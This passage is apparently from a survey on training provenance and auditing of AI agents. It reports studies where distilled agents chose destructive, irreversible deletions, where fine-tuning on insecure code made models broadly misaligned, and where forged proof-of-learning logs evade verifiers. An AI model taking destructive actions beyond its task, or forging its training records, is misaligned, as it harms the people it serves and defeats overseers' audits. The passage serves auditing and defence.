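Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect with agent trajectories in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting a file or account was correct, until it deleted things readily. They then had the teacher work on safe tasks, such as listing directories, and discarded every trajectory that mentioned deletion, removal or any of about two dozen similar words. They trained a student on the remaining trajectories and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving it.

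The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials (8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs), against 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of this increase comes from training on short plans, which teaches a model to act at once instead of investigating. To measure this effect separately, Dang and colleagues trained a comparison student on data from a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format. The comparison student acted destructively in 6.9% of trials. In another test, where agents could investigate first and their tool calls took effect, 33.9% of the original student's runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, against 11.2% for the comparison student and 6.4% for the untrained model.

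Dang and colleagues also had another language model check the filtered trajectories for any hint of destruction. It removed one of 1,200, and the habit persisted. One possible reason is the earlier filter. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's output and left examples for only 22 to 52 of the 60 original prompts, so the pattern of what was missing could have reflected the teacher's habit. Each surviving trajectory would then look safe, and only an archive that included the discarded ones would reveal the pattern. This can't be the full explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the habit still passed on. The researchers couldn't find what carries the habit. They recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on inspecting the data.

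### Influence that leaves no text

In on-policy distillation, the method that Ye and colleagues used for instructions, the student writes all the text, so the archived trajectories contain none of the teacher's words. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears and found that it passed to the student this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, even though they had screened the text for bears and related words. An auditor would need the teacher's probabilities or the teacher itself to reconstruct what the student learned from.

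Reinforcement learning with a model as judge leaves even less, a single number per attempt. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The student's preference shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small. For example, a shift of 0.035 on the paper's scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animal names being compared by about 7%. But the effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favorites. An archive of scores is therefore incomplete without the judge's identity and prompt.

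Training data that means nothing to a reader can still reveal the prompt that produced it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, in theory, no other prompt predicts a teacher model's answers as well as the one that produced them. To search for that prompt, their program first fits a block of adjustable numbers, placed where the system prompt would go, until the model predicts the training data well. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. On number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal, it recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts after looking at examples, never named the right animal. The program worked even on data that had failed to change the student model trained on it, but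 it was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by adjusting its activations instead of its prompt.

A shop that lost its refund document might recover the gist from archived answers in this way, although a ten-instruction procedure is harder to reconstruct than a sentence about cats. The shop would need the full text of the answers and the model it started from.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

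In emergent misalignment, a reader can easily see the flaw in the training data but not its effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful, on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

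Those figures come from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which repeated the experiment with more questions. In GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently worse after training on insecure code, and three more were worse in one of two runs.

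On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehavior appeared. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the study, was still well behaved after 8 of 40 training steps. Two developers could therefore archive identical trajectories and have very different models, depending on when they stopped training.

The prompts also affect what a model learns from the answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues did not see emergent misalignment when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. An archive that kept the answers without the prompts would not show why one model became misaligned and the other didn't.

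Apparently harmless data can have a similar effect. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper cited here as *Position* (2026), describes a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to general questions, 54 (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. Rates this low are fragile because they shift with the questions, the judge and the cutoff scores (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). The length of the training answers can also matter. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths.

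Domingues and colleagues used a stricter design, with 13 datasets, eight models and, for 12 of the datasets, a control that paired the same prompts with good answers. Models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment, so the content of the answers matters. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. An auditor who reads the shop's training conversations can therefore find bad examples, but can't rule out side effects without testing the model.

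### What is lost when logs keep only hashes

Some training logs save space or protect privacy by storing only a hash of each trajectory, a short string computed from its text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. If the shop had stored only hashes, its compliance officer could use a copy of a conversation to confirm that it was the one used in training. Without a copy, the officer could not find out whether the conversation involved a supervisor.

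In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) studied whether researchers can trace a behavior back to the training runs that taught it. Nautiyal used rewards to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to one nonsense word with another, and wanted to examine each rollout separately. The logs held only hashes, so Nautiyal had to load a checkpoint saved at step 100 and generate new responses as substitutes.

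These responses were not used in training, and they came from a model that had already learned most of the behavior and used the planted word in 82% to 93% of its responses. A second batch from one of the checkpoints reversed the conclusion about whether the method worked. With the original text, Nautiyal could have examined the responses used in training, including those from when the model was still learning the behavior.

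### Storage and personal data

Text takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, a trajectory at Liu and colleagues' length limit comes to about 260 kilobytes, and 10,037 of them would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. Even if all 3,352,057 sessions were that long, they would need only about 880 gigabytes, less than many ordinary disks hold.

A teacher's probabilities take a lot of space to store. The models in Tang and colleagues' main experiments choose among 50,304 possible tokens at every position. At four bytes each, the full set of probabilities for one trajectory of 65,536 tokens would take about 13 gigabytes. For many trajectories, it takes less space to keep the teacher's weights and recompute the probabilities when needed. A 27-billion-parameter teacher, at two bytes per number, takes up 54 gigabytes once. This isn't possible when the teacher or judge is a commercial model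 that its provider might retire, so in that case the developer should save the model's exact version name and everything it returned.

Personal data is a stronger reason to keep less. Refund conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, and Liu and colleagues warn that sharing their trajectories or models derived from them requires access controls and a privacy review. The shop can replace names and addresses with placeholders, but it should do so before training, because if it cleans only the archived copy, the archive will no longer match what the model learned from.

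An archive doesn't need to keep everything. In a pipeline like SkillCore's, the most valuable records are all versions of the trajectories used in training, followed by the trajectories that the quality checks rejected. The millions of sessions in which no skill loaded contain a lot of personal information and little about the skills, so it is probably enough to keep the selection code and a count of those sessions.

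A customer may still ask the shop to delete a conversation that it has already trained on. Deleting the file doesn't remove its influence from the weights, so the shop should replace the file with an entry containing the hash, the date and a short description without personal details, such as "refund of $240, sent to a supervisor".

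## What can a provenance log prove?

Every entry in a provenance log, including a hash kept in place of a deleted conversation, helps an auditor only if the shop made it at the time of training and hasn't changed it since. If the log is an ordinary text file, the shop can rewrite it at any time, and a disputed $450 refund would give it a motive. Software companies developed methods for handling this problem in ordinary programs years ago. Those methods cover most of the refund agent's history, but not the training step.

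### Hashes, signatures, attestations and append-only logs

SHA-256, a hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold identical files by comparing hashes. The hashes don't show how much two files differ, because deleting a comma from the refund document changes the hash as thoroughly as deleting the supervisor rule. An auditor needs both versions of the text to see what changed.

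A hash is a poor way to hide a short text. Anyone could hash every refund amount up to $10,000 and see which one matches the logged hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a secret random string to short or personal entries before hashing them.

The manager digitally signs the hash of the refund document with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the private key approved exactly that file. It isn't evidence that the file is accurate, and a thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures.

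An attestation is a signed statement about a particular file, for example that the adapter with one hash came from the dataset with another. Because the statement contains the adapter's hash, nobody can pass it off as a statement about a different adapter.

In an append-only log, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. The shop owns the log, so it could recompute every later entry to hide the edit. It therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as its auditor, whose copy would expose a rewritten log. These checks can't detect a training run that the shop never logged.

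### The refund skill's chain

Suppose the refund document contains the sentence "Refunds above $200 must go to a supervisor." The shop generates training conversations from the document, trains an adapter on them and logs five links. Later the manager changes "must" to "should". The shop then generates new conversations and trains a new adapter. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

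| Link | What the shop logs | Hash with "must" | Hash with "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill document | The whole skill folder | 3f9a | c071 |
| Dataset | The training conversations, the document's hash, and the model that wrote the answers | 81d4 | 5be2 |
| Code and settings | Training program, software versions, learning rate, random seed | 6a20 | 6a20 |
| Starting checkpoint | The base model's weights | e95c | e95c |
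| Resulting checkpoint | The adapter, with the hashes of the dataset, code and base model | 27b8 | f43d |

Changing one word in a document changes its hash, and the new hash appears in the dataset's entry. The code and the base model stay the same. Retraining would have changed the adapter's hash even without the edit, because two training runs on identical inputs normally produce slightly different weights. A new adapter hash is therefore no evidence that the wording mattered.

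If the manager edits the document and nobody retrains, the file on disk has the hash c071, while the log traces the running adapter to 3f9a. A compliance officer can see from this mismatch that the agent wasn't trained on the current text. To claim that the old adapter came from the new wording, a dishonest shop would have to replace 3f9a in the log, sign the altered entries again and recompute everything after them. The auditor's copy of the latest hash would still expose the change.

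The dataset needs a more careful hash than the document, because an auditor may want to check one conversation without receiving all of them. A Merkle tree makes this possible. A program hashes each conversation, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With 10,000 conversations, the shop can prove that one of them was in the dataset by showing that conversation and 14 other hashes. The root stays valid even after the shop deletes a conversation, as long as it keeps that conversation's hash.

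*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that starts with a Merkle root over the identifiers of all training documents and a fingerprint of the initial weights. At each checkpoint, the training program adds the step number, the documents in the batch, the test results and a fingerprint of the new weights. The root fixes the text of the documents only if each identifier is a hash of that document's text.

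The starting checkpoint also matters because an adapter works properly only on the exact base model it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that no existing dependency manager enforces this pairing. If the log included the base model's hash, the shop's software could refuse to load the adapter on any other model.

### How developers record the links

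*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attestations for the whole training run. They cover the data and its versions, the training scripts, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and details of the run such as its start and end times. The developer issues signed attestations in the format of in-toto, an open framework for software attestations, and binds them to the digest of the finished model. A company that downloads the model can then confirm that the claims are about that exact file.

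Before the company uses the model, an automatic gate checks the evidence and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what was missing. Tan and colleagues explain how they would test the gate but report no results yet. Their list has no separate item for a skill document, so the shop would have to enter it with the data.

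NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, a toolkit for running and scoring agents, records the link between a skill document and a trajectory. A developer points a run at a folder of skills, and the toolkit labels each result with the folder's path, a short hash of its contents, and the skills' names and descriptions. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the hash is needed because some programs improve a skill by repeatedly rewriting it in place, so the path alone can't distinguish the versions. If the shop raised its refund limit while still collecting conversations, these labels would separate the old-rule conversations from the new-rule ones.

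The stamp shows which skills were available to the agent, but not whether the agent used them, because NeMo Gym leaves loading them to the agent's own software. Two runs can also differ in more than their skills, since making skills available in Anthropic's Claude Code also turns on plugins, memory and other files that the agent finds for itself.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a chain of records that continues after training. The institute specialized DeepSeek models for planning problems such as scheduling, in five stages: further pretraining, fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a manifest, a file listing its inputs and outputs, as soon as it finishes. One copy stays beside the output, so the record travels with the weights, and another goes to a central registry. The deployment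 manifest matters because a service name doesn't identify a model version. For example, the shop could swap the adapter behind the name "refund-agent" without any change visible to its customers.

The institute also labels how strong each link is. A link is exact if a stage read the manifest of the stage before it, a path match if the two stages only recorded the same file location, and missing if there isn't enough information. A path match is weaker evidence because it would succeed even if somebody had replaced the checkpoint at that location, whereas a hash would reveal the replacement.

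### How an outsider can check the log

Suppose a regulator investigates the $450 refund and has access to the shop's systems. Its technician could:

1. Hash the weights that the agent is running on and look for the result in the log. If it isn't there, the shop deployed a model it never logged, or somebody altered the weights.
2. Check the signatures, and compare the log's latest hash with the copy that the auditor holds.
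3. Hash the archived document, conversations, code and base model, and compare the results with the log.
4. Repeat the steps that should give identical output every time, such as filtering the data or converting a file to another format.

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend dividing the work this way, so that only the training step needs some other kind of assurance. The log leaves a gap there because an attacker who controls a shop's training machines could produce a poisoned adapter with a valid chain of attestations. Release pipelines have a similar weakness. Early in 2026, attackers got into the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. A compromised pipeline can put valid signatures on malicious files because it is the legitimate source of the signatures.

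An outsider can check an ordinary program by compiling the source code again and comparing hashes. Retraining a model and comparing hashes usually fails. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers affects the last digits. That order varies between runs, and the small differences grow over many training steps. The regulator should therefore expect the hashes of the original and retrained adapters to differ, whether or not the shop is honest.

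### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking the training step by repeating parts of it and tolerating small differences. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs which examples it used, signatures of those examples, and the settings. A verifier loads the saved weights W at step t, trains for k steps on the logged examples, and arrives at its own version, W′. It accepts the segment if

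distance(W at step t+k, W′ at step t+k) < δ.

Jia and colleagues wanted owners of stolen models to be able to prove they had trained them, and argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training honestly. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log needs some unnaturally large jumps. The tolerance δ for differences between the repeated and logged results has to be larger than the difference between two honest repeats on different hardware, and much smaller than the difference between two complete training runs.

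Logging an adapter this way takes little storage. One the size of Zhang and Qi's takes up 24 megabytes, or about 72 with the running averages that a typical optimizer keeps for each weight, so 100 checkpoints would need about 7 gigabytes. A hundred copies of a full 27-billion-parameter model would need more than 5 terabytes, even without the running averages.

Zhang and colleagues showed the same year, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), that forging can take less computation than training. Their most practical attack starts with a stolen final model. The forger picks starting weights and invents checkpoints along the straight line from those to the stolen weights, so close together that neighbors differ by less than δ. Then the forger alters the training examples slightly until training on them barely moves the weights. When the verifier loads a fake checkpoint and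 trains from it, the weights hardly change, so the next fake checkpoint is within the tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depends on lenient verification settings. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had allowed the weights to differ by 10% after 100 steps, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues allowed only 1% after 10 steps. But they then built attacks that work across different settings, with a fraction of the computation needed earlier. One exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest updates. The forger makes those updates genuine and fakes others that the verifier never checks. Scaling the tolerance to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues still concluded that nobody can build a provably robust check without a better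 theory of how training behaves.

A forged log can also misrepresent the data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the result as an apparent contradiction, in which a model was both trained and not trained on the same examples. A shop could use such a log to tell a customer that the agent was never trained on their conversation. One proposed defense fixes the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, and tests whether the model has memorized the logged examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the inventors of this defense had tried it only against single attacks, not combinations.

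Forging gets harder if the trainer has to commit to each checkpoint before knowing which ones the verifier will examine. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer posts a Merkle root of its checkpoints to a shared ledger after every pass through the data. Random numbers generated after the posting then determine which training segments the verifier repeats. If a fraction s of the segments is fake and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. If half of the segments are fake, five checks catch the forger 97% of the time. If 1% are fake, five checks catch the forger about 5% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 300 checks. Small forgeries could matter, since Qiu and colleagues saw earlier skills disappear quickly.

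Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 training runs, some honest and some with reversed updates, wrong labels or invented records. It rejected at most 4.4% of the honest runs and scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. Repeating the selected segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The verifier also had to train a comparison model, which brought the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of one training run. The models had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the largest was about a twelfth the size of one skill adapter and far smaller than the base model.

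### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation followed stated rules without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. For the shop, such a proof would show that the adapter came from the logged conversations while keeping both the conversations and the weights secret.

The trainer first commits to the weights and data. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the contents, but it also lets the trainer prove facts about individual values inside. The trainer then writes the training step as equations over whole numbers and proves that it knows intermediate results that satisfy all of them. Most of the equations come from multiplying tables of numbers, where each entry of the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up again. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer's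 reply halves the remaining problem, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false total has a negligible chance of passing every round.

Producing these proofs is slow because the trainer has to account for every intermediate value. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves individual steps of adapter training, including the forward pass, calculating the updates and applying them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the examples came from a declared dataset, and combines the proofs of all the steps into one short certificate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's score on a test without covering the training process.

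| System | What the proof covers | Parameters in the model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One training step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for the commitments | Under 4 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One training step, with its data | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the final certificate |
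| Liang and colleagues | One test of a finished model | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

The times come from different hardware and input lengths, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate that Liao and colleagues' system takes about a thousand times as long to prove a step as to run it. Suppose the shop trained on 1,000 conversations three times over, one conversation per step, and needed new commitments each time. At Liao and colleagues' rates, the proofs would take one graphics processor about 10 days with their smallest model and 28 days with their largest. That might be acceptable for a refund agent that a regulator has asked about, but not for one that the shop retrains every week.

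Xia and colleagues describe two less demanding methods. The shop could train inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that signs a statement about the code it ran, but then the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Or several companies could run the same training on systems set up to eliminate the random variation, with a referee to settle any disagreement, which works if at least one company is honest. The second method also shows that training can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions, although ordinary training can't.

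Liang and colleagues' approach is the only one of these that directly tests a model's behavior. The auditor chooses what to measure, the shop commits to its weights, and then the auditor reveals the test examples, so the shop can't tune the model to them. Finally, the shop proves the score without revealing the weights. The published times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to given text, so it would be harder to test whether an agent brings in a supervisor halfway through a long conversation. The proof also doesn't show how the shop trained the model.

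### What a valid log leaves open

If the shop's log passes every check, including a proof of each training step, the regulator knows that this adapter came from this document and these conversations. The agent may still approve a $450 refund by itself. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only after a rare trigger. Unwanted behavior can also arise without an attacker. Dang and colleagues trained models on harmless-looking file listings, and the models readily deleted things, even though a log of their training would have been correct.

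A log helps the regulator investigate because it identifies the checkpoint to test, the conversations to search and the version of the document to compare. If the shop never kept a log, nobody can produce one later. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with ordinary software, where a developer who loses the record of a build can usually run the build again. A shop that retrains from its surviving files gets another adapter, and a difference between the two doesn't show whether the original came from those files. The Shenzhen institute's system lets developers register old runs, but only from configuration files and checkpoints that still exist.

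### One recipe, many models

Training runs can vary enough to change whether a model works at all. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance: the base model, the data, the procedure and settings, the software, and the rules for what may vary at random. A provenance log with all five links in the refund skill's chain describes a recipe and one model trained with it.

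Choi and colleagues first surveyed the public descriptions, or model cards, of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of the 198 cards in their random sample, 65% listed the training settings and 56% listed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Only three cards reported results from more than one run. No card in that sample or among the 100 most downloaded models reported how often training failed.

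They then trained models to detect made-up answers to questions. They combined nine base models, from the small BERT-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B, with four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times with different seeds, for 2,124 runs in total. The seed determined which examples a run drew from a fixed pool, their order, and the starting values of any new weights. A run failed if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50.

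One recipe, RoBERTa-large with 2,000 examples, had a mean score of 0.884. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several scoring little better than guessing. Across the study, 27 recipes had a mean above 0.70, and 15 of those failed in more than 10% of their runs. A team using one of these recipes could log every input correctly and still deploy a model that didn't work.

Choi and colleagues propose adding a recipe card to the model card, with the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. If all N runs succeed, the limit at 90% confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/N). This gives a limit of 37% after five successful runs, and it takes 22 to bring the limit below 10%. BERT-base with 500 examples had no failures in 59 runs, for a limit of 3.8%. DeBERTa-v3-base had three failures, for a limit of 11%, so the card lists a failure rate under 10% as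 "not established". Only 9 of the 36 recipes had a limit below 10%. The extra runs took between 7 minutes and 2.6 hours of compute per recipe.

A recipe card doesn't apply to new data. When Choi and colleagues used the reliable BERT-base procedure to find made-up statements in dialogues instead of question answers, it failed in 20 of 29 runs, and on summaries it failed in 5 of 29. These are small classification tasks, and the exact rates probably don't apply to agents. But the shop should still treat its refund agent as a new recipe after the manager changes "must" to "should", because the training conversations change with the document. It could define failure as sending fewer than 95 of 100 large test refunds to a supervisor, train 22 adapters, and count how many fail. The adapter it deploys also needs its own test, since a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that this one succeeded.

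Outsiders have to trust the shop's count, because they can't confirm that it includes every run. An append-only log would help if the training software added an entry at the start of each run, before anyone knew the score. The log would then include runs that the shop later discarded, unless the shop trained them on a machine that didn't write to the log.

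## What happens to the records when training continues?

Suppose the refund agent passes its tests, and a month later the shop trains the same weights on a second skill, handling complaints about late deliveries. None of the refund records change. The skill document keeps its hash, the archived conversations are still the ones the agent learned from, and the log still connects them to the checkpoint produced by the refund training. But customers now talk to a later checkpoint, which may handle refunds differently.

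Training a refund agent further on delivery conversations can ruin its refund skill because a neural network doesn't keep each skill in its own set of weights. To reduce the loss on the new conversations, the training program adjusts weights that also contribute to refunds. The new data contain no refund conversations, so damage to the refund skill doesn't raise the loss, and the program will make a change that ruins that skill if it helps with deliveries. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The log for the new checkpoint correctly lists the refund checkpoint as its starting point, so a reader could easily assume that the new agent has both skills.

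### Five skill families in a row

In October 2026, Qiu and colleagues published a direct test of this for internalized skills and saw earlier skills collapse within ten steps. They used TaskBench, a public Microsoft benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into a plan. For example, a request to pay an electricity bill and then attend an online meeting about it calls for two skills in the right order, each with its details filled in. A plan succeeds only if it matches the reference exactly, including every skill identifier, detail and link between steps.

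Qiu and colleagues divided TaskBench's 100 skills into five families of 9 to 40 skills, such as daily life, language and speech, and retrieval. They trained a model on one family at a time, using 1,000 example requests, and tested it on 2,186 others. In the test, the model saw only the user's request, without skill names or documents. They tried supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), GRPO, and SKILL0, the schedule that gradually withdraws skill files. The table shows results for the language skills as training moves on to the retrieval family.

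| Exact-match success on language requests | Supervised | GRPO | SKILL0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after learning the language skills | 77.45% | 84.31% | 84.07% |
| Steps of retrieval training until success reached 0% | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| At that point, with the correct skill names in the prompt | 76.96% | 84.07% | 77.70% |
| With the names, after further retrieval training | 58.82% | 57.60% | 0% |

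The language skills stopped working about 6% of the way through one pass over the retrieval examples, which takes 125 steps in the supervised run. They didn't come back during the 126 steps that the researchers followed. The collapse is more certain than the exact step at which it happened. In a longer run with a smaller SKILL0 model, success first reached zero at step 18.

Exact matching doesn't explain the zeros, even though one wrong detail fails the whole plan. Qiu and colleagues repeated the supervised run at eight learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At one of the slower rates, the model still scored 95 out of 100 at step 30 for naming the right language skills. By step 35 that score was zero, and the model had begun to get retrieval requests right. Slower training only delayed the switch. No learning rate produced a checkpoint that had learned the retrieval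 skills and kept much of the language skills.

### Losing access and losing the skill

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the old skills were gone by taking a checkpoint that failed all 408 language requests and adding the identifiers of the correct skills to the prompt. Success rose from 0 to 69.85%. The identifiers contain no details or steps, so the model still had to build the rest of each plan.

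The untrained model, given the same names in its prompt, picked the right skill for 92.65% of the requests but got no complete plan right. The name of a wrong skill from the same family brought the trained checkpoint back to only 6.86%. A description of the skill in words, the name of an unrelated skill and random text had no effect. Some of the training had therefore survived, though perhaps less than a whole skill. The untrained model scored 70.10% on the same family when it received the correct argument fields as well as the names, so the trained checkpoint may have kept mainly its knowledge of which fields each skill needs.

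Qiu and colleagues distinguish between skill-addressing forgetting, in which the model can still carry out a procedure but no longer does so in response to an ordinary request, and skill-execution forgetting, in which it fails even with the right skill name in its prompt. In their runs, models lost access to the skill first and then the skill itself as training continued. After 126 steps, the supervised model scored 54.66% with the skill names in the prompt, and the GRPO model scored 37.01%. The SKILL0 results conflict. Success with the names fell to zero within 20 steps in the main experiment but was still 82.84% after 126 steps in the smaller model. Putting the full text of the skill in the prompt helped only for a while, as the SKILL0 model then solved 58.33% of the language requests after training on one further family and none after two.

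An auditor should care which kind of forgetting has occurred, especially when looking for a behavior that the shop wants gone. Suppose the agent once learned to split large refunds into two payments, and after the delivery training it no longer does so in any test. If the agent has only lost access to the behavior, a prompt with the right cue could bring it back, and that cue might be just the old name of the refund skill. The auditor can report that the behavior didn't appear under the prompts tried, but not that the model has lost it.

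The old skill document is useful here even if nobody has loaded it for months. In TaskBench the exact identifier worked and a description didn't, so an auditor who has to guess the wording may miss the right cue. With the document, the auditor can test ordinary requests, then the same requests with the skill's exact name, and then with the full text. If the agent sends large refunds to a supervisor only when the name is present, some of the training remains, and the shop needs to fix the agent so that ordinary requests trigger it. If the agent fails all three tests, the skill is probably gone, although a different prompt or a little retraining might still revive it.

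### Forgetting that reverses by itself

The timing of a test can also mislead an auditor. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies until it could recall every fact, then continued training it on new people whose biographies overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although those biographies never reappeared in training, before declining slowly and permanently.

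The collapse comes from what the facts have in common. Inside the model, each fact has a representation, a list of numbers from which the later layers read off the answer. Because the representations share some structure, correcting an error on one new fact moves all of them a little. In a simplified model of the process, the representation h of an old fact changes over time according to

dh/dt = −α δ,

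where α is the share of structure that the facts have in common and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all come from one region of the possible answers, δ pushes every representation toward that region, and the model stops producing answers from outside it. The old facts keep nearly the same positions relative to each other, so the information survives.

Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes with them too. The network rescales its representations to a fixed size, so a large shared part leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Training then undoes the push, and the old facts become readable again. The lasting damage comes from smaller changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating. Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the shared push from the model, and the collapse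 disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts.

The collapse that Qiu and colleagues reported looks similar. Each new family's plans use only that family's identifiers, and the model all at once stopped naming the old identifiers. Nobody has tested whether the cause is the same. The old skills in TaskBench did not recover by themselves.

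### Uneven losses in a longer training sequence

In *ACLArena* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through four training stages of the kind developers use for commercial agents. The model learned mathematics, then web-style search, then e-commerce customer service, and finally how to follow detailed instructions. The search and e-commerce stages began with supervised fine-tuning, to teach the model to call tools, and continued with reinforcement learning. The other two stages used only reinforcement learning.

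| Last stage completed | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The search score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 during the e-commerce stage, almost to where it had been before any training, then rose to 33.5 while the model practiced following instructions. The model kept nearly all its mathematics gains through the search stage, lost them all in the e-commerce stage and recovered little. An auditor would find one search stage in the log, with its data and checkpoint, but could not infer any of these scores from it. A test result that is one stage old could be too high or too low.

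Wang and colleagues also examined where in a text the changes occur, by taking answers written by the mathematics-stage model and checking whether each later checkpoint ranked the same next token first. Later checkpoints almost always agreed with the original model where it had been nearly certain. The changes were concentrated where it had been unsure, and in an agent's work those places often involve a choice, such as which tool to call. A refund agent could therefore keep its familiar phrasing after the delivery training but make a different choice about the supervisor, so a quick look at its transcripts wouldn't be a reliable test.

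A model can forget even while training on a single task. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) saved 100 checkpoints while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but at least three checkpoints had solved 4,553. Some of that gap is luck, since a model that can almost answer a question will sometimes get it right. But when Bian and colleagues used the old checkpoints as teachers for the best one, its average score across seven question-answering tests rose by 2.8 points, and two other models gained 2.6 and 7.4 points, so some of the forgetting was real. For the shop, an archived training run in which the agent correctly involved a supervisor isn't evidence that the finished agent will.

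### Why robot models hardly forget

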